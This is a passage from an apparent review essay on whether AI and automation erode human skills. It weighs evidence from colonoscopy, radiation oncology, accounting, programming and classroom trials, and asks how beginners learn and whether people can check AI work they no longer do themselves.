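These findings suggest that the water operator would quickly regain her skill at pouring, stirring and reading the beakers. She would probably have more trouble remembering the order of steps in a rare emergency, or working out why two readings disagree. Her guesses of the dose from the look of the river might also become less exact, as the long-haul captains' flying did. Nobody seems to have tested this directly. Her twenty years of practice should slow all these losses.

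### Finding the way without GPS

Satellite navigation has taken over a mental skill for many people. Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) tested 50 regular drivers on finding their way through virtual environments without help. According to *Cognitive Debt*, a review of research on AI and thinking, people who had used GPS more over their lives had somewhat worse spatial memory, with correlations of −0.20 to −0.22. Correlations of that size would mean that GPS use accounts for only 4% or 5% of the variation in spatial memory.

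Dahmani and Bohbot retested 13 of the drivers three years later. Those who had used GPS more in the meantime showed a steeper decline in spatial memory that depends on the hippocampus, a brain region involved in navigation. *Cognitive Debt* concludes that GPS caused the decline, but 13 people are too few to support that, and nobody had assigned them to use GPS or avoid it. Drivers whose sense of direction was already getting worse may have used GPS more for that reason.

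There is also no sign that technology in general weakens people's minds. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 57 studies and more than 400,000 older adults, in which people who used technology had a lower risk of cognitive impairment. This doesn't show that technology protects them, since people with failing memories may stop using computers. It also doesn't conflict with the GPS study, because using a phone every day could keep someone mentally sharp and still make her worse at finding her way home without it.

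### Conditions that speed or slow decay

The table rates how strong the evidence is for each condition.

| Condition | Effect on skill | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| More time without practice | Greater loss | Strong for the first year. Weak on the rate after that, because few studies last so long. |
| Thinking tasks, compared with physical ones | Greater loss | Moderate. Arthur and colleagues found a clear difference, and the pilot studies fit it. |
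| Need for accuracy, compared with speed | Greater loss | Moderate across all skills. Weak for skills with a physical component, where Tatel found similar monthly rates. |
| Practice beyond the first success | Smaller loss | Moderate. Experiments support it, but Arthur and colleagues had few results to pool. |
| Practice spread over several days | Smaller loss | Strong in research on memory. Arthur and colleagues did not test it for work skills. |
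| Occasional practice during the gap | Smaller loss | Moderate. Tatel found slower loss of accuracy, and Haslbeck and Hörmann found that recent practice predicted precision. |
| More complicated tasks | Possibly smaller loss | Weak. The complicated tasks were also more often real ones. |
| Test conditions unlike those in training | Greater loss | Weak. Only four results came from changed conditions. |
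| Fixed sequences, compared with continuous tasks | Unclear | Conflicting. |
| Letting attention wander while a machine does the thinking | Possibly greater loss of navigation and diagnosis skills | Weak. Casner and colleagues tested 16 pilots once. |
| Heavy use of GPS | Possibly greater loss of spatial memory | Weak. The study followed only 13 people over time. |

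## Whether AI weakens experienced professionals

Most skill-decay experiments test people who have stopped practising, but professionals who start using AI usually keep doing the same job. A doctor whose software points out suspicious growths still watches the screen and decides what to remove. Her unaided performance could fall because she gets less practice at spotting them, or because she is used to help and looks less carefully without it. Researchers have looked for this decline mainly in colonoscopy.

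In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the large bowel and looks for growths called polyps. Some polyps are adenomas, which can turn into cancer, so the doctor removes them. The usual measure of an endoscopist's quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. The AI systems used in colonoscopy analyse the video live and mark anything that looks like a polyp.

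### Four clinics in Poland

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that installed such a system in late 2021 as part of a trial. The equipment turned the AI on or off automatically according to the date, so the same doctors had help on some days and none on others. The researchers compared unaided examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with those from the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each clinic after the change, while the doctors were getting used to the system.

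All 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience. Before AI was introduced, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 unaided examinations, or 28.4%. Afterwards, they found them in 145 of 648 unaided examinations, or 22.4%. The rate fell at every clinic. If the drop was due to the doctors, they missed adenomas in about one in five of the patients in whom they would previously have found them.

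Budzyń and colleagues also compared the odds of finding an adenoma (the chance of finding one divided by the chance of not finding one) in the two periods. After they adjusted for differences between the patients, the odds ratio was 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89), where 1 would mean no change.

These doctors probably hadn't forgotten how to recognise a polyp. They had decades of practice, only three months had passed, and they were still doing nearly half of their examinations without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who rely on AI become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when it is off. They cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which people's eyes moved around the screen less when AI was marking polyps. A doctor who has learned to wait for the marks might keep waiting for them when the AI is off. Her unaided performance would then fall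 even though her skill was intact, and she might recover quickly.

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) interpret the findings more favourably in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the study. They think doctors may shift their attention from spotting polyps to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole bowel lining and judging which growths matter. They call this "skill reallocation" and consider it unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities that doctors need when the AI is off or wrong. But the Polish researchers did not measure whether the doctors got better at anything else, and even if the doctors did, a patient whose adenoma is missed on a day without AI is still worse off.

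### Other explanations for the Polish result

The mix of patients may have changed midway through the study, because Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022 and the clinics used the free capacity to see more people from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. The later unaided patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex but could not fully adjust for why patients had come, because the reason was missing from the records for 37% of them.

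When the doctors used AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations. This is lower than their unaided rate before the AI arrived, though chance could explain the difference. In a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials, AI raised the detection rate by about eight percentage points. With similar patients and a similar benefit, the Polish doctors should have reached about 36%. Either the AI helped them much less than it helped doctors in the trials, or their own contribution had dropped a great deal, or the later patients had fewer adenomas.

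Budzyń and colleagues point out that comparing only the days with and without AI in the second period would have made AI seem to raise detection from 22.4% to 25.3%. They suggest that some of the benefit in randomised trials may arise in the same way, because the doctors in those trials were also using AI on other patients and may have got worse without it.

Margondai and colleagues summarise the published criticism of the Polish study. The researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent looking while they withdrew the camera, and they studied only 19 doctors. The average number of adenomas found per examination fell by a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43. Critics object that this fall was not statistically significant, but the study was too small to rule out chance even for a fall of that size. The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind (0.062 per examination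 before and 0.063 after), but these are so uncommon that the doctors could have missed many more of them without it showing in the results.

The clinics with the highest detection rates at the start also had the largest falls. At one of them, the rate dropped by 12 percentage points from 39.7%. Some of this is probably regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. But that wouldn't explain why the average across all four clinics fell, unless they all happened to have an unusually good autumn.

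The researchers became more cautious. Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that the drop "points to a genuine change in behavior". Later, replying to van de Sande and colleagues and other correspondents, they called the study hypothesis-generating and asked for better trials to determine whether the effect was real. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) also treats the result as an early signal that could be due to the season, a trend over time or a change in patients.

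### Three clinics in Norway

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies between 2021 and 2025. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, aiming for at least 100 examinations in each phase. Six were experienced, having each done more than 1,000 colonoscopies, and the other seven were fairly new. The doctors found more polyps with AI, but their unaided detection afterwards was not significantly different from before.

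The table compares the Polish doctors with the six experienced Norwegians.

| | Budzyń and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues, experienced group |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 | 6 |
| Unaided examinations | 795 before, 648 after | 1,075 before, 1,045 after |
| What counted as a find | At least one adenoma or cancer | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| When doctors worked unaided again | On days without AI, while still using it on other days | After the AI had been removed |
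| Detection before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% |
| Detection with AI | 25.3% | 26.7% |
| Later unaided detection | 22.4% | 27.2% |
| Odds ratio, later unaided against before | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89), adjusted for patient differences | 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12), unadjusted |

Among the experienced Norwegians, three found polyps more often after the AI phase than before it, and three found them less often. The mix of patients had shifted here too, with more coming because of symptoms in the last phase and fewer for a check-up after earlier polyps or cancer. Doctors find polyps in about half of these check-ups, so this shift alone would slightly lower the detection rate.

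### How far the two studies disagree

The Polish finding of deskilling and the Norwegian result could reflect the same effect, because their confidence intervals for the odds ratio overlap between 0.76 and 0.89. An odds ratio of 0.8, for example, fits both studies. At that ratio, a doctor who used to find something in 28% of examinations would find something in about 24%. The Norwegian result makes a fall as large as the Polish estimate unlikely, but it does not rule out a fall of four or five percentage points. If the true effect were the same in both countries, chance would produce a gap at least this wide between the two estimates about 7% of the time.

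The studies also counted different things. Norway's registry records polyps that the doctor judges to be at least 5 mm across, because this is quick and needs no laboratory report. The Polish measure includes smaller adenomas. If doctors who are used to AI mainly overlook tiny growths, this would lower the Polish figure but not the Norwegian one. The number of advanced adenomas found in Poland did not change, which weakly supports this explanation.

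Pedersen and colleagues emphasise that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so the Polish effect may be temporary and disappear once doctors stop using AI. That would fit the explanation based on attention. Even a temporary effect would be a problem for a hospital that plans to keep its AI and needs its doctors to cope when the system fails.

The experienced Norwegian endoscopists may also have relied very little on the AI, since it did not improve their detection even while it was on. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that experienced doctors may have been less enthusiastic about a tool meant to improve their performance, and some of the endoscopists found its sound signal disturbing. Highly experienced endoscopists in a randomised trial, *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*, did not benefit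 from AI either. Someone who ignores a tool has no reason to get worse when it is removed, so the Norwegian study is a weak test of what happens to experts who depend on one.

### Three years at one Japanese hospital

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed endoscopists for much longer. Their hospital put AI in half of its examination rooms in 2021. They compared 2,356 examinations with AI and 2,356 without it over three years, matching the patients on recorded characteristics. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of examinations before the AI arrived kept getting better at finding them without it. Weaker doctors showed no significant change in how often they found adenomas unaided.

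This is some evidence against a large and lasting loss of skill. But doctors can improve over three years for many reasons, and the hospital had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so ordinary learning could have masked a small loss. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes the study as reassuring but notes that some of the researchers had developed the AI system.

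The matching may also not have worked well. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, noted that the doctors found 31 invasive cancers without AI and only 16 with it, and suggested that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura answered that the cancers averaged about two centimetres across, so the AI was unlikely to have made a difference, and that the two groups of patients probably differed in unmeasured ways. This defence of the AI is plausible, but it also makes the study's other comparisons less certain.

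### A year in radiation oncology

In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026) studied the planning of radiation treatment for cancer, which requires broader judgement than the narrow visual task in colonoscopy. A plan has to deliver enough radiation to the tumour while sparing the healthy organs around it. Dosimetrists draw up the plans, physicists look after the machines, and doctors guide the treatment. A hospital group in North America introduced an AI system that produced a first plan for staff to adjust, and the researchers followed its use for 12 months. They held 24 interviews and five workshops, and observed 52 sessions in which staff thought aloud as they worked. The 42 participants included eight administrators.

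By the hospital's usual measures, the system succeeded, making planning 15% faster and the plans slightly better. But after some months, a senior doctor told the researchers, "My intuition is rusting." He used to sense at once when something was wrong with a complex plan, but now did so less often. Ehsan and colleagues call this "intuition rust". A physicist said that all the AI's suggestions had begun to look right to him, even when they weren't perfect. By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower and less proficient at planning by hand.

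Some of the evidence comes from the researchers' observations rather than self-reports. One dosimetrist, who would normally draw up three or four candidate plans by hand, now often stopped at one or two after seeing the AI's, which gave her less practice. The plans were still acceptable, so the hospital's figures would not have revealed the change.

It is much less clear whether anyone's skill had declined. In one workshop, the researchers asked "a couple of dosimetrists" to make a plan without AI. They managed, but took longer than they used to. The exercise was small and informal, and the researchers report no timings from before the AI was introduced. One dosimetrist said she would struggle to keep up with her caseload without the system, but she might struggle even with her skill intact if the hospital now expected faster work.

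The workshop setting may also have influenced what people said. Participants discussed their worries together, and Ehsan and colleagues describe how one doctor's remark about losing instincts helped others see the danger. People who hear a colleague use a vivid word like "rusting" may recognise a real change in themselves, or may start to describe ordinary doubts that way. The researchers also changed the AI system during the study, adding a display of what colleagues had decided in earlier cases and why, so staff did not use the original version for the full 12 months.

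The interviews are good evidence of how experts might lose skill without their managers noticing, but they cannot show how often this happens or how large the loss is. One participant made at least one plan a week without AI to stay in practice. The researchers might have learned more by timing people like this against colleagues who always planned with AI.

### The accountants whose software went away

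The accounting firm described by Crowston and Bolici is a rare case in which an employer removed the automation and then saw what its staff could do without it. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* reports that the accountants had used the system for more than a decade. The system was ordinary automation, not AI. After the firm removed it, Tapani Rinta-Kahila and his colleagues found that the accountants had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

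This is stronger evidence of dependence than an interview about rusty instincts, because the staff had to do the work and could not. It also covers a much longer period than any of the medical studies. But nobody tested the accountants before the software arrived, so it is hard to say how much skill each of them lost. In a firm that has automated a task for ten years, some of the staff may never have learned it. The firm depends on the software either way, but refresher training would help only the people who once had the skill.

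The case also shows why such losses can stay hidden. While the software ran, the accounts were presumably correct, so the firm had no reason to ask who could produce them by hand. One administrator at the cancer hospital asked the researchers, "If everything looks good, what exactly is the problem?"

### Programmers, and what people say about their own skills

Programmers have taken up AI faster than people in most professions, so they are an obvious group to test for deskilling. But according to Margondai and colleagues, the evidence in software engineering consists of industry data on code and programmers' own reports. Data on code measure what programmers and AI produce together, not what the programmers could do alone. Shen and Tamkin's randomised trial of 52 software engineers tested people without AI, but it measured what they had learned from a new task, not whether they had lost an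 old skill. A direct test would give experienced programmers comparable problems to solve without AI before they adopted it and again after a year of daily use.

In a June 2026 survey of American health workers cited by Scientific American, 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. Their concern is a reason to investigate, and it may make staff more willing to practise without AI. But the figures don't measure how many have actually lost skills, and some may never have used AI for the skills they are worried about.

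People are also poor judges of their own skill. The airline pilots the Flight Safety Foundation described overrated theirs. Radiation specialists who say their intuition is rusting may be underrating it, or they may have noticed a decline that a test would confirm.

### A study that could settle the question

The accountants' case shows that a group of experienced workers can lose the ability to do a task after software has done it for years. The best evidence of a decline with AI is still the fall at the four Polish clinics, but it is not yet clear that the AI caused it. No study has shown that AI permanently weakened professionals who were already good at their jobs. The studies that found no decline are too small, or too unlike ordinary reliance on AI, to rule one out.

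A better study would randomly assign some endoscopists to use AI on most days for a year and others to continue without it. Both groups would examine randomly chosen patients without AI at the start and end of the year. Researchers could use the group without AI to detect any change due to the season, the patients or ordinary learning.

Suppose AI lowers unaided detection from 28% to 24%, which fits both the Polish and the Norwegian results. To have an 80% chance of finding a drop that size, researchers would need about 3,900 unaided examinations from each group at the start and again at the end, or more than 15,000 in all. If each doctor did 100 at each stage, that would take nearly 80 doctors, and somewhat more to allow for differences in how much individuals change. A study this large is possible, since the Japanese hospital alone did almost 19,000 colonoscopies in three years.

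Budzyń and colleagues call for crossover trials, which need fewer doctors because each one works both with and without AI, in random order. But if the effect of AI lasts, it would carry over into the unaided period of those who used AI first, and a short trial could make a lasting loss look small.

The researchers should also switch the AI off at the end of the year and test the doctors immediately, then again a few weeks later. A quick recovery would suggest that they had only stopped looking so carefully, while a slow one would suggest lost skill. Recording how long they looked and where their eyes went would help to distinguish the two. Other professions could start more cheaply, by having staff do a few standard cases unaided before the AI arrives and every year afterwards. The repeats matter because a one-year trial would reveal little about losses like the accountants', which came to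 light after more than a decade.

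## Whether AI keeps people from becoming skilled

Most of the doctors in the colonoscopy studies had learned their trade before they used AI, and the seven fairly new ones in Norway were too few to show much about learning. Someone who starts out with AI risks never becoming skilled, which is called never-skilling, because the machine may do the work that would have taught her. Researchers can test for this by having some people learn a task with AI and others without it, then testing everyone without AI. A lesson can take less than an hour, so researchers can fairly easily assign people at random. The evidence on learning is therefore better than the evidence on experienced professionals, though most of it covers a single session.

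### Maths practice in a Turkish school

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. About fifty classes took part in four 90-minute sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students worked through practice problems, and then they sat an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, and both the practice and the exam counted towards the students' grades.

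Only the practice period differed between classes. One group of students had just their textbook and notes. A second could also use GPT Base, a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and worked much like ChatGPT. A third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with extra instructions. These included the correct solutions, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and a direction to give hints without revealing the answer.

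Students with GPT Base scored 48% higher in practice than those without AI, but 17% lower in the exam. Students with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher in practice and about the same in the exam. These are percentages of low marks. In an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, students without AI averaged 28 out of 100 in practice and 32 in the exam. GPT Base raised the practice mark by about 14 points and lowered the exam mark by about 5.

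Bastani and colleagues think the main reason is that students used GPT Base as a "crutch", rather than that it taught them wrong methods, which would be mis-skilling. The students' most common message to it was "What is the answer?" When the researchers asked GPT Base for the answers to the 57 practice problems, it was right only 51% of the time. But its mistakes mainly hurt students' practice marks. Students did not do clearly worse on an exam problem when GPT Base had often been wrong about the matching practice problem.

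GPT Tutor avoided the harm, but its students learned no more than those with a textbook, even though they more than doubled their practice marks. They believed they had done better in the exam, and the GPT Base students did not notice that they had done worse. A school that judged either tool by homework marks or students' opinions would have overestimated its effect on learning. The exam came straight after the practice, so it measured what students learned in one session, not what they would know at the end of the year.

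### Programmers and an unfamiliar library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied people who already had a skill and needed to extend it. They recruited 52 programmers, more than half of whom had at least seven years' experience. None had used Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) that helps Python programs do several things at once. The programmers had 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it. All could search the web, and half could also use a chat assistant that ran on GPT-4o and could write the complete solutions. Afterwards they took a quiz without AI, in which they had to find errors, read code and answer questions about how Trio works.

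The AI group averaged about 50% on the quiz. Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme supported the research, gives the other group's average as 67%. That implies a gap of about 17 percentage points, but the reported gap of 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz is closer to 15. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

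The gap was widest on the questions about finding errors. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical programmer with AI. Some of these errors were hard to fix without understanding how Trio worked, so people who never ran into them missed a chance to learn this.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users into six patterns.

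| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the rest | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
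| Had it find and fix errors again and again | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The twelve people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as programmers without AI. The other twelve averaged about 33%. But people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener or better programmers to begin with. Each row has only two to seven people, so the exact scores mean little.

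Still, some people typed out the assistant's code by hand instead of pasting it, and although this took longer, they did no better on the quiz. This suggests that thinking about the code matters more than typing it.

The programmers were paid a flat fee and told to finish as fast as they could. Someone who expected to use Trio at work the following week might have asked more questions. But Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with AI agents, which can do a whole task without the user having to ask any questions. It may also be hard to get learners to practise unaided. In two pilot studies, between a quarter and about a third of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway.

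### Lost skill or lost effort

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) report three randomised trials with 1,222 American adults, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. Some participants had a GPT-5 assistant that had the solution to each problem, so they could type "answer?" and copy the reply. After about ten minutes the assistant disappeared without warning, and everyone was given three more problems to solve alone. They could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on getting answers right.

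| Trial | People analysed | Solved alone, after AI | Solved alone, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeated | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first trial probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, but anyone with AI could pass by copying its answers. They excluded 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, so the group without AI lost more of its weakest members. The second trial fixed this by testing everyone beforehand without AI, and the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6.

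People don't forget how to add fractions in ten minutes. Some of the gap came from reduced effort. People who had used AI skipped more problems in every trial, although the difference in the second trial could be due to chance. People who have just had instant answers may find it tedious to work out a fraction by hand, especially for no extra money. But even if they would have solved all the extra problems they skipped, skipping would explain only about half of the gap.

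Missed practice could explain much of the rest. The people without AI had just worked through a dozen similar problems and had seen the correct solution whenever they made a mistake. In both fraction trials, one of the three test problems was identical to one they had already done. People who had copied the answers missed this practice.

How people used the assistant fits that explanation. In the second trial, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used it to get answers, and they solved 65% of the test problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, almost as many as people without AI. The groups had not differed significantly on the test beforehand, though people again chose how to use the assistant.

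These trials are therefore better evidence of lost effort and missed practice than of lost skill. Both could still matter for learning. Liu and colleagues suggest that people who get used to instant answers find unaided work harder to bear, so they ask for help sooner and practise even less. To test this, researchers would have to follow people for longer than fifteen minutes. They could also pay participants for correct answers, since a gap that disappeared with payment would reflect effort rather than skill.

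### Learners who did better after using AI

Some people keep part of what they gain from AI. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant, which suggested replies during chats with customers. According to *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026), the agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average, and newer and less skilled agents gained the most.

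Yao (2026) notes in *When the Scaffold Stays On* that when the assistant stopped working, agents who had been using it still handled chats faster than they had before it arrived. Less experienced agents had also begun to communicate more like the best ones. This evidence comes from people doing their real jobs, which makes it in one way more informative than an hour in a laboratory. But it covers one kind of work at one company, and an outage is a rougher test than a planned exam.

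Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Coach not crutch*, found a similar benefit in randomised trials of writing. They taught 2,238 people five principles of professional writing, such as keeping it short. Some then practised on a badly written cover letter with an AI tool that instantly revised it according to the principles. Others practised alone or not at all. Everyone then rewrote a different letter without AI.

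The people who had practised with AI wrote better letters than those who had practised alone, by 0.38 standard deviations, and the advantage was just as large a day later. They had pressed only about a quarter as many keys while practising. The practical benefit was more modest, as people choosing which applicants to interview picked the AI group's letters 54% of the time and the other group's 50% of the time.

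In another trial, 2,997 people wrote a letter by themselves. The next day they improved it with either the AI tool, comments from professional editors or help from Google. In a later test without help, the AI group scored slightly higher than the editor group and clearly higher than the Google group. But the scores measured how well people followed the five principles that the tool had been built to apply. They show that people learned those principles, but are much weaker evidence that people became better writers in general.

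Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, tested knowledge instead. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Half could use ordinary AI tools, including ChatGPT. On a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, these students scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead, and they wrote somewhat better essays unaided. Some students broke the rules during the first test, more often in the AI group, but this could explain only a modest part of the gain.

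The students with AI spent 12% less time on writing and 10% more on reading and looking things up. Those who mainly had ChatGPT explain things still had higher test scores a week later. Others had it write for them, and their essays improved, but the improvement disappeared once they had to write alone.

### Answers, explanations and feedback

In several of these experiments, people who asked AI for explanations learned more than those who asked it for answers. The Turkish trial is the only one in which researchers randomly assigned learners to a chatbot that gave answers or one that gave hints. But the chatbot that gave hints also had the correct solutions, so the hints may not account for the whole difference. In the other experiments, people who asked for explanations may simply have been better learners. The pattern is consistent enough to be a sensible guide, but nobody has yet measured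 how much a typical learner would gain by asking for explanations instead of answers.

Trying the task first probably helps too, because a recruit at the water plant who works out a dose before looking at the controller's figure can see how far off she was.

This may matter less when the AI's work shows the learner how to do better. In a further trial by Lira and colleagues, people who only looked at a letter that the AI tool had revised improved as much as people who practised with the tool. They could already write, and the revised letter showed them the five principles in use. An answer such as 17/20 doesn't show a learner how to work with fractions.

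*ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* describes a trial with 274 people in which those who received maths help written by ChatGPT had learning gains of 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who had no help.

Learners also need to find out whether their work is good. A support agent who sends a suggested reply soon sees how the customer reacts, and Tsipursky thinks this may be why the agents learned while the Turkish students did not. Chess players get the same kind of feedback from a computer opponent. Yao cites research by Gaessler and Piezunka in which training with chess computers raised players' ratings by about 11 points a year. Like the Go professionals, these players still chose every move themselves.

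The results also depend on what people would have done without AI. In the cover-letter trial, people who practised alone did no better the next day than people who had not practised, presumably because nobody told them what they were doing wrong. An AI tool could easily improve on that. The programmers without AI could run their code and see it fail, so they learned a good deal from practice, and those with AI learned less.

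### Practice records since ChatGPT

Records from online learning can show what happens over years in which students can use AI whenever they like, which an hour-long trial cannot. But the records don't show which students used AI.

ALEKS is an online maths platform with more than four million users a year. Sina Rismanchian worked with Cosyn and Kurd-Misto (2026) and others at its owner, McGraw Hill, to compare two kinds of problem. Students can paste a word problem into a chatbot, but a graphing problem is harder to hand over because they still have to draw the graph in ALEKS. FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI* reports that by late 2025 the time spent on a word problem had fallen by 31% among high school students and 27% among college students, but hardly at all among the youngest pupils. The time spent on graphing problems stayed about the same.

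Many colleges let new students practise on ALEKS and then retake a placement test under supervision. Before ChatGPT, students got about 80% of the word problems right on these tests. Afterwards they got about 60% right, but did no worse on graphing problems. A general decline in schooling, such as one caused by the pandemic, should have affected both. The researchers could not see whether anyone used AI, and something else might have made students worse at word problems in particular. But students did better on word problems when unsupervised, which is hard to explain without AI.

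Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete, from 2018 to 2025. He looked for signs of AI use, such as solving more problems at the first attempt and making fewer quick corrections. After ChatGPT appeared, users who showed these signs more strongly gained about 18 fewer rating points, or 6% of the average gain. The difference was not clear among those who also took part in two elite contests that ban AI. Among recent users who reached one of the contests, a shift towards these signs was associated with higher team scores, though this could be due to chance.

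Yao attributes this to the contests' qualifying rounds, which also ban AI and keep out people who have let it replace their practice. That is plausible, but programmers also solve more problems at the first attempt as they improve. The link with higher scores may therefore have little to do with AI.

Nobody yet has data that would show whether AI keeps people from becoming skilled across a whole population. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) proposes linking records of people's AI use, with their consent, to tests of what they can do without it.

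### The routine work that trained beginners

Beginners at work often learn by doing the simpler parts of an expert's job. If a machine takes over those parts, or lets the expert manage without help, beginners can miss out on learning even if they never use AI themselves.

Matthew Beane described this in a 2019 study of surgical trainees. In traditional open surgery, the surgeon needs another pair of hands, so a trainee takes part throughout. In robotic surgery, the surgeon sits at a console and can control the instruments alone. According to Yao's summary, trainees' help became less necessary and the approved way of learning surgery stopped working. Some trainees found other ways to learn, by specialising early, rehearsing with simulators and videos, and taking opportunities to operate with little supervision. Determined beginners can therefore get round the problem, but a hospital can hardly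 rely on that to train all its surgeons.

*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) makes a similar argument about software. New graduates used to start with bug fixes and routine features, the tasks AI can most easily do. Companies so have less reason to hire them, and those they do hire may learn less because they use AI from the start. The paper cites a ten-week experiment by Jošt and colleagues in which 32 students learned a web programming tool. Those who relied more on AI acquired less skill, but weaker students may have relied on it more, so the experiment doesn't show that AI caused the difference.

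Italy's temporary block on ChatGPT in 2023 suggests that junior programmers can do worse with AI even while they are using it. Kreitmeir and Raschky examined the work of 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers share code. According to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), less experienced programmers worked faster and wrote better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became slightly slower at routine tasks. The beginners had evidently not lost the ability to work alone. But ChatGPT was only a few months old then, and today's tools are much better at programming, so the same block might now slow beginners down.

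Working with AI affects some beginners differently from others. Yao describes a three-month experiment by Autor and colleagues in which practising patent lawyers drafted documents with AI. On a later task without AI, senior lawyers who had used it did better than senior lawyers who had not. Junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average, but more of them did well and more did badly. The researchers think AI sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others.

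Hiring matters because beginners who aren't hired can't learn on the job. In August 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen published *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, an analysis of American payroll records. They found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development, had fallen by 13% since late 2022 relative to employment in less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown.

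AI is only one possible cause. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and many technology companies cut back after hiring too many people during the pandemic. The three economists allowed for this by comparing workers within the same company, which removes the effect of troubles that hit all its staff equally. This method does not rule out that companies short of money stop hiring beginners first, as they often have in the past. If that is the main reason, the jobs may return when business improves. If companies are cutting these jobs because AI can do the work, they may not notice the harm for years, since *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* estimates that someone who started in 2025 would not be due for senior design work until sometime between 2030 and 2035.

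Payroll records would also miss what happened to Beane's trainees. They had jobs and attended the operations, but many of them mostly watched.

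## Whether people who no longer do the work can still check it

Beane's surgical trainees mostly watched the kinds of operations they may one day have to supervise. Many companies likewise plan to have AI do the work and people check it. Critics think people can only check work they could do themselves, so reviewers who stop practising gradually get worse at reviewing. Defenders reply that checking is a separate and often easier skill, and that machines can do much of the checking too.

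Both sides can point to everyday examples. Anyone can check a finished sudoku in a minute or two, even if solving it would have taken them an hour. But someone who can't read Polish can't check a translation from it.

The water plant has both kinds of check. Anyone can see that a glass of tap water is cloudy, but by then the water has left the plant. To find out in time whether the controller has set the right dose, someone has to run the beaker test, which is how operators used to choose the dose. Checking is easier than doing the work when a quick, reliable test can catch a bad result before it does harm. Without such a test, the checker has to redo part of the work.

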